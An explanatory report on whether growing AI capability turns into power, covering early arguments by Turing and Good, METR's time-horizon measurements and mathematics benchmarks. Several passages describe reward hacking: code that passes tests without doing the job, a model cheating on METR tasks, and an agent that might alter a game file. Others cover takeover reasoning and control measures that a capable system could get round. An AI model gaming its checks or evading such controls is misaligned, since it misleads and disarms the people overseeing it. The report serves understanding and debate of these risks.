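# The growth of AI capability across intellectual fields, and how capability becomes power in the world

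## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as translating, proving theorems or writing programs. For most of its history, the field produced systems that did one job each. Today's best-known systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, attempt almost any task that a user can put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of their users at almost a billion.

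A common argument for worrying about the progress of these systems has four steps:

1. AI systems perform better and better on a widening range of intellectual tasks.
2. Good performance on intellectual tasks gives a system the ability to change the world.
3. A system with aims that nobody intended would use that ability for those aims.
4. So the cost of getting a system's aims wrong rises as the system improves.

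*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reduces this argument to the claim that more capable systems create larger-scale risks. Other versions go much further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that broke speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 14 chains, from 12 speakers, that end with a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) wiping out humanity because its goals have no place for people. The study's reconstruction of this reasoning includes steps about the system's goals, but none about how it would gain the means to override anyone. That is assumed to follow from its being "vastly more capable". The four-step version states the link from capability to power as a separate claim, so it can be disputed. It is also more modest, since it does not claim that any present system has bad aims or that catastrophe is likely.

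Capability is what an AI system can do, as shown by its success on tasks. A model may have a capability even if it fails a task because a user worded the question badly, or declines the task because its developer trained it to.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against opposition. Someone can have great capability but little power, like a brilliant prisoner, or the reverse, like a dull heir to a throne. Everyday talk of "intelligence" blurs the two, and some formal definitions combine them by measuring intelligence as success in reaching goals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this blurring in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and treat it as what is at stake.

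Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It differs from misuse, in which a person who means harm uses a system that follows instructions. A system pursues a result, in the behavioural sense used here, if it keeps steering towards that result when circumstances change. This does not require an inner life, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI could pose a threat only if it were conscious. High capability also does not automatically bring good aims. Philosophers call this claim the orthogonality thesis, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as, roughly, the view that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship.

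### Turing in 1951 and Good in 1965

The argument is about as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early form of it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He questioned the common view that nobody can make a machine think for them, and proposed a fairly simple machine that would learn from experience under a schoolmaster. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would look up how its earlier choices in similar situations had turned out. In time it would also treat other conditions as desirable because they had often accompanied pleasure. It would have no hands or feet, so it would play chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and converse by typewriter.

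Turing turned to consequences only in the last paragraph. He thought that once the method had started, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He gave almost no support for this second step of the argument beyond the word "therefore". He did not explain how a machine with a typewriter would get from outthinking people to controlling them, or discuss what it would want control for. In another remark of the same year, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he allowed that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", so he had at least noticed that a thinking machine depends on things outside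 it.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which AI capability could grow. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", by which he meant a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

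The quotation in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops there, as quotations of the passage often do. The original sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, which raises the problem of misalignment. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. It does depend on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not set off an intelligence explosion.

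### From a text predictor to an agent

Turing and Good wrote about machines that did not yet exist. People now apply the argument to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Each is a neural network, a very large collection of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The model gets its knowledge from training, which sets the weights, rather than from programmers writing it in by hand.

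A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a passage and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Since the passage comes from a real document, the actual next token is known. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process with more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips,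 and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a network to predict text gives it something like ability, because documents contain the last lines of proofs, the diagnoses at the end of case reports and the moves of recorded chess games. A network that predicts those well must have learned something about proofs, diseases and chess.

A pre-trained model continues text, which is less useful than doing what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Turing's two keys were a forerunner of this method. In one variety, the reward depends on the preferences of human raters. The other, which has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming, uses tasks whose results a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, writing out its intermediate steps,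 known as a chain of thought. A program then tests whether the final answer is correct or the code runs as it should, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that people haven't taught it.

The same procedure can also lead to misalignment, because it rewards whatever passes the check. If the tests are poor enough, code that merely recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers earns the same score as code that does the job.

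On its own, a trained model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The model writes a command to open a file. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text the model reads next. The model then writes a change to the code, and the scaffolding saves it, runs the tests and returns the error messages. The loop continues until the model produces a final report or some limit stops it. Developers can connect a web browser, a store of notes or an email account in the same way.

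Two agents that run on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do in the world, depending on their tools and permissions. For example, one may be allowed to read a folder and the other to send payments. Testing the model by itself will not reveal this difference.

### What a chess engine lacks

Chess programs show that a system can be very capable without being powerful. No one fears them, even though they beat every human player by such a margin that, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, a person who teams up with one can hardly do better than defer to it. A chess program has narrow capability, which means it does one kind of task. General capability is success across many kinds of task, including tasks the developers did not have in mind. The two differ by degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts even AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules,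 as general-purpose, because people can adapt it to a variety of tasks.

Making a chess engine stronger at chess would not give it power, because its search covers only positions on a board, which do not include people, money or computers. An internet connection would not help either, since the engine would still only output moves such as knight to f3. A robot arm would let it move the pieces. If its owner bet on its games, its skill would begin to move money, but only through the bets the owner chose to place.

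A program that only plays a board game lacks two things it would need to have power in the world. The first is breadth, which means some working knowledge of the world beyond the board and outputs that bear on that world. With breadth alone, it would be much like Turing's machine at its typewriter, an adviser that has power only to the extent that readers act on what it types. The second is tools and permissions, which turn its outputs into actions without a reader in between.

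An AI could find new ways to pursue its original goal without being given a more ambitious one. A game engine that only scores positions can win only by playing well. A general agent with the same instruction to win, and with access to the computer that hosts the game, could also alter the file that records the position or interfere with the opposing program. Its broader capability would let it find these methods, and its access would let it use them.

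Today's agents have some breadth and some access, which is why people apply the argument to them and not to chess engines. This may not give agents much power, because power includes getting one's way despite opposition, and people who object to what an agent is doing aren't bound by fixed rules as a chess opponent is. They can revoke its password, cut the electricity, or use their own AI systems against it.

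### Where people leave the argument

Each step needs its own support, and there are people who accept one and stop before the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept only the first step of the argument. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that power must follow. In their account, humans became powerful through knowledge and tools rather than better brains, since the biological differences between ancestral and modern humans are small, and AI is another tool for people to use. They divide the worry about superintelligence into two stages, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They argue that those who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first stage and hope to prevent the second by giving AI systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. A defender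 of the argument's second step, that capability becomes power, can reply that the knowledge and tools came from intellectual work, which AI systems are learning to do.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as money or influence. Someone may accept that a capable system could change a great deal and still doubt that a wrong aim would lead it to try, because most aims are limited. A system that wants a particular result may have a quicker route to it than first gathering money or influence, and would then have no motive to accumulate extreme amounts of either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines this objection and argues against it. The paper concludes that the argument for AI takeover is credible on current research, but does not claim that it has been established.

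One can also accept the third step and reject the fourth. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contend that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering and include giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs. If such limits hold, a more capable system with bad aims can do little more damage than a less capable one. But the limits have to hold against a system that is getting better at finding ways round them, and the people who set them have a constant incentive to loosen them, because an agent with wider permissions is more useful.

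*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defends a stronger form of the fourth step, that misalignment becomes both more likely and more severe as capability grows. Their reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. They illustrate it with an apocryphal nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making many tiny, useless ones. A less clever manager would probably have met the quota with more ordinary nails. It takes some ingenuity to find a way to raise the number of nails without making useful ones, and a more capable optimiser is more likely to find it.

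A simple calculation distinguishes the weaker and stronger forms of the fourth step, which are easy to confuse. Let *p* be the probability that a system is seriously misaligned and *h* the harm it would do in that case. The expected harm is *p* × *h*. The four steps, if they hold, show that *h* rises with capability, but they don't show how *p* changes. If a new generation of systems could do ten times the harm but was twenty times less likely to have the wrong aims, the expected harm would fall by half. Bengio and colleagues expect *p* to rise as well, but an optimist can answer that a more capable model also better understands what its users meant.

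## How the length of tasks AI can complete is measured, and how it has grown

Showing that AI systems are getting better at intellectual tasks requires a scale that can compare models released years apart. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are poorly suited to this. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model scored 13.4% when the benchmark came out, and a later one, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7%. Models have clearly improved, but the percentages don't show how large the improvement is, or how it compares with a gain on an easier test. Benchmarks also stop measuring progress as scores approach 100%.

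In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a scale that rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon is not the time the model spends; agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

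### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR describes its method on the web page where it keeps its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check whether an attempt at each task succeeded. The longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

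METR then pays professionals in those fields to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needed one hour and another four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times its own quality testers needed.

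Next, METR gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Programs and human reviewers check the runs for reward hacks, where the model succeeds by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones:

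*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of logarithms is zero, so *p* is σ(0), which is one half. METR finds the *h* and *β* that best match the model's successes and failures, then repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval.

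Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, can serve as an example. On METR's original tasks it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In minutes, *h* is 289. A probability of 0.8 requires σ(*x*) = 0.8, which holds when *x* is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. So:

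*β*(log 289 − log 27) = 1.386
*β* = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

For a task that takes a person one hour, the curve then predicts:

*p* = σ(0.585 × (log 289 − log 60)) = σ(0.919) ≈ 0.71

The same calculation gives about 43% for an eight-hour task. The curve is quite flat, so the model's success rate falls by only about two-fifths when a task is made eight times as long.

The curve used to estimate time horizons has only two parameters, and one of the original paper's main authors explains in a note for METR that it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. The Decoder therefore read too much into the curve when it noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models and concluded that the model is mainly better at longer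 tasks.

A predicted success rate of 50% is also an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely among them. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in each group could rely on the model much more than the 50% figure suggests.

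### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its measurements, with 228 tasks, up from 170. The first five values below come from that release.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
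| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values predate it and the values for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came after it, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is probably somewhat larger than the table suggests.

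The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes technology enthusiasts' excitement about the result, which some took as a sign that AI was "taking off". But the result gives little indication of how far the model exceeds the range these tasks can reliably measure.

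Even if the true value were exactly 16 hours, the horizon would have grown about 275-fold in three years. That is roughly eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

### Three doubling times from one table

In its January release, METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. For each period, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For the longest period, METR had to combine the new measurements with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not test again.

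If the horizon had grown at a steady exponential rate, all three periods would give about the same doubling time. The shorter doubling times for later periods suggest that growth sped up. Forecasts depend heavily on which period's rate is used. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a year of growth would bring the horizon to about 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 hours at the middle one and 93 hours at the fastest.

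Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the original collection, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the growth trend steeper. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

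The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

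This matters for the 89-day figure because models crossed the easy stretch during that period. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February. But growth stayed fast beyond the easy stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 3.7 months. That doubling time is a rough estimate because it is based on two models, but it is well below the seven months that METR first reported.

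### When the model cheats

METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. The figure is lowest if those attempts count as failures and highest if they count as successes. METR does not regard these numbers as robust.

The formula shows how scoring can make such a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.6 Sol's curve were as flat as that of Opus 4.5, with *β* = 0.585. The model would then succeed on about 45% of 16-hour tasks if its horizon were 11 hours, about 70% if it were 71 hours, and about 84% if it were 270 hours. So changing the score from failure to success on around four in ten of the attempts at such tasks could raise the horizon 25-fold. Since the collection has few tasks longer than 16 hours, METR has little evidence of where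 the curve falls to 50%.

When a model fools the scoring program, its attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure can therefore understate the model's capability, meaning what it can do when it tries, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR can reduce the problem by fixing or removing tasks that are easy to cheat on, as it did for some tasks in version 1.1.

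### Objections to the tasks and the human times

METR's version 1.1 contains only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of these and estimated the rest. The main author acknowledges in a note that this makes the results for single models uncertain. For Opus 4.5, the interval on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author admits not knowing whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

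In defence, the author argues that the long-run trend matters more than any one model's value. Because task lengths vary so widely, even large errors in the human times hardly change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports this. It recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

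The recent speed-up is less certain than the long-run trend. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the main author, pointed out that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of its long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much growth accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, which the available data can't rule out. Those testers would have finished sooner than typical ones, so the tasks would look shorter than they should and the newest models' horizons would come out too low.

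Another objection is that the testers are unfamiliar with the context of each task. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but someone who already knows a company's code would often need much less time. METR accepts this and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

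Other choices push the horizons down. METR leaves out failed human attempts, though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's author replies that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so including every failure could overcorrect.

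The most serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. METR largely accepts the premise, having found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The main author adds that anything a program can mark can also become training material, so a benchmark made of such tasks tends to overstate what the models can do.

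Human time may not be the right measure of difficulty for every kind of work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours the job takes. The METR author does not know why.

The time horizon can also understate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a member of METR's staff, points to agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. These projects would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. The tasks were very well specified, which supports Naam's point that tidiness makes a large difference. The results also show that agents had exceeded the range METR's scale could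 measure on the kind of work that suits them best.

Even allowing for METR's answers, models have become much better at self-contained technical tasks, and the improvement has been fast for years. The horizon is a poor guide to how long a job an employer could safely hand over, partly because some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure horizons at that reliability. The main author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with almost no errors in the tasks or their scoring. The horizon also differs by orders of magnitude between fields. OpenAI's figures for its own research, in *Research acceleration* (2026), show that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

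### The November 2026 update

METR recognised that its tasks were becoming too short to measure AI agents' progress. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that the organisation had to build much longer ones. In an essay the following month, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could produce suitable software tasks fast enough to keep up with the agents through the end of the year.

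On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. The exponential rise continued, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That lies between the rates METR had found in January for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so there was no sign of a slowdown on the longer tasks.

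However, the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured, but METR has still timed few people on the longest ones.

The update also tested judgment, which matters for research because someone has to decide what is worth doing. In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. In another, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs.

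Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if the bar was lower than usefulness, such as a competent proposal that METR still wouldn't choose to run. Newsroom America does not explain where METR set the bar, so it is unclear whether the best designs were nearly useful or only less bad. Either way, models had improved within a year but were still much worse at designing evaluations than at coding.

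Training probably explains part of this, because no program can immediately check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Finding out may take months, and experts may still disagree afterwards.

Progress is harder to make and to measure when checking the work is slow and uncertain. Sayash Kapoor, whose doubts about the step from capability to power appear earlier in this report, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

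## How widely the gains have spread across intellectual fields

METR's time horizon comes almost entirely from software and research tasks, so its rise could reflect progress in just one field that suits language models. In July 2025, METR tested this on nine existing benchmarks in other kinds of work, from contest mathematics to driving.

### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

To put a benchmark on the horizon scale, METR had to know how long people take to do its tasks, but few benchmarks include that information. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* describes some improvised solutions. For OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates a desktop computer from images of the screen, METR increased the lengths of human demonstrations because people fail more than a quarter of the tasks. For a mathematics exam with 15 questions and a limit of 180 minutes, a METR researcher estimated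 how long a contestant should spend on each question. For another set of mathematics problems, he timed himself with a small app he built.

Many benchmarks also publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon *h* and the steepness *β* of METR's curve. In those cases METR assumed that *β*, measured here per doubling of task length, was about 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It then found the horizon at which the curve predicts the observed score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and a model scores 75%. The horizon is about 19 minutes if *β* is 0.6, but about 12 minutes if *β* is 1.2. METR warns that any single benchmark's result is fairly noisy.

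In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Its own software tasks were in the middle of that group. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind (six doublings at four months each give a factor of 64). The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which may explain some of the gap. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling roughly every 20 months on a different measure. METR gave no horizon for questions about videos, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

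METR acknowledged that its choice of fields could make AI look better than it is, because people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR also covered too few fields with slow progress to know whether they would catch up or stall.

AI models' computer use has caught up, at least on tests. According to TecAdmin's (2026) roundup of vendors' figures, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the OSWorld benchmark. People scored 72% on the original. Since the tasks differ and the new figure is the vendor's own, this doesn't show that the model uses a computer better than a person. Still, the score is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can reason but can't operate a desktop.

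### Mathematics problems with known answers

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of original problems written by professional mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4* says these can take experts weeks to solve. A model being tested can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A grader then compares this with the known answer.

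The best score at launch was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's new flagship, scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The first and last scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected errors across 42% of FrontierMath in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, which left 43. A model that answered a faulty problem correctly might have received no credit, so the early scores were probably too low. But the effect is small compared with the rise in scores. Even if no model could have received credit on any of those 19 problems, a model that scored 5% on the full set would have scored about 8% on the rest.

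OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath also invite suspicion, because the company paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld some of them as a check. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, one would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. There are too few problems to conclude much more than that.

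A right answer is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than a proof. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models used numerical shortcuts to solve two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who had not intended them to be solved that way. Another contributor thinks that models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had tried to prove it in his own research and found that the truth was subtler. Grading only final answers will catch an unproved assumption when it is false, but not when it happens to be true.

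### Problems nobody had solved

Unlike ordinary test questions, open problems have no existing solutions for a model to have memorised, but this also means there is no answer to compare its work with. The usual remedy is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms, so a referee doesn't have to read a long proof to know that it is valid.

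FrontierMath Erdős uses this method. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems of varying importance. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult and that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within 72 hours and for at most $300, without human help or internet access.

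In the first results, from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none. Almost the same system had therefore scored 97.6% on one test of hard mathematics and 3% on another within weeks. The Erdős problems are harder, since generations of mathematicians have failed to solve them, but the requirement to write proofs in Lean also matters. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct proof of an Erdős problem but use up its budget before finishing the Lean version.

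Epoch then made further attempts with Astra under looser rules, and the model's total rose to five solved problems. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all of Astra's attempts, including the benchmark run, cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts each, so a score based on a single attempt depends partly on luck.

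These failures are informative because companies' announcements usually leave them out. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. Tao also pointed to undisclosed costs, unknown amounts of human guidance and uncertainty about how much of a solution had already been published.

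The same caution applies to OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Readers can infer little from the total about how important the results are or how often the model fails. According to Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. But three, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous in their fields, and Adamczewski and Bloom call their solution a watershed for AI in mathematical research.

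### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. It implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a trillion, nearly 38 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis is true.

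Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Lean confirms only that an argument establishes the claim written in the file, so reviewers also had to check that the claim was the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

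Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked the code and found that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 25 November Anthropic staff published a version of about 76,000 lines, made with Claude's help. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day, Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Accepting the result therefore doesn't require trusting Anthropic. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize.

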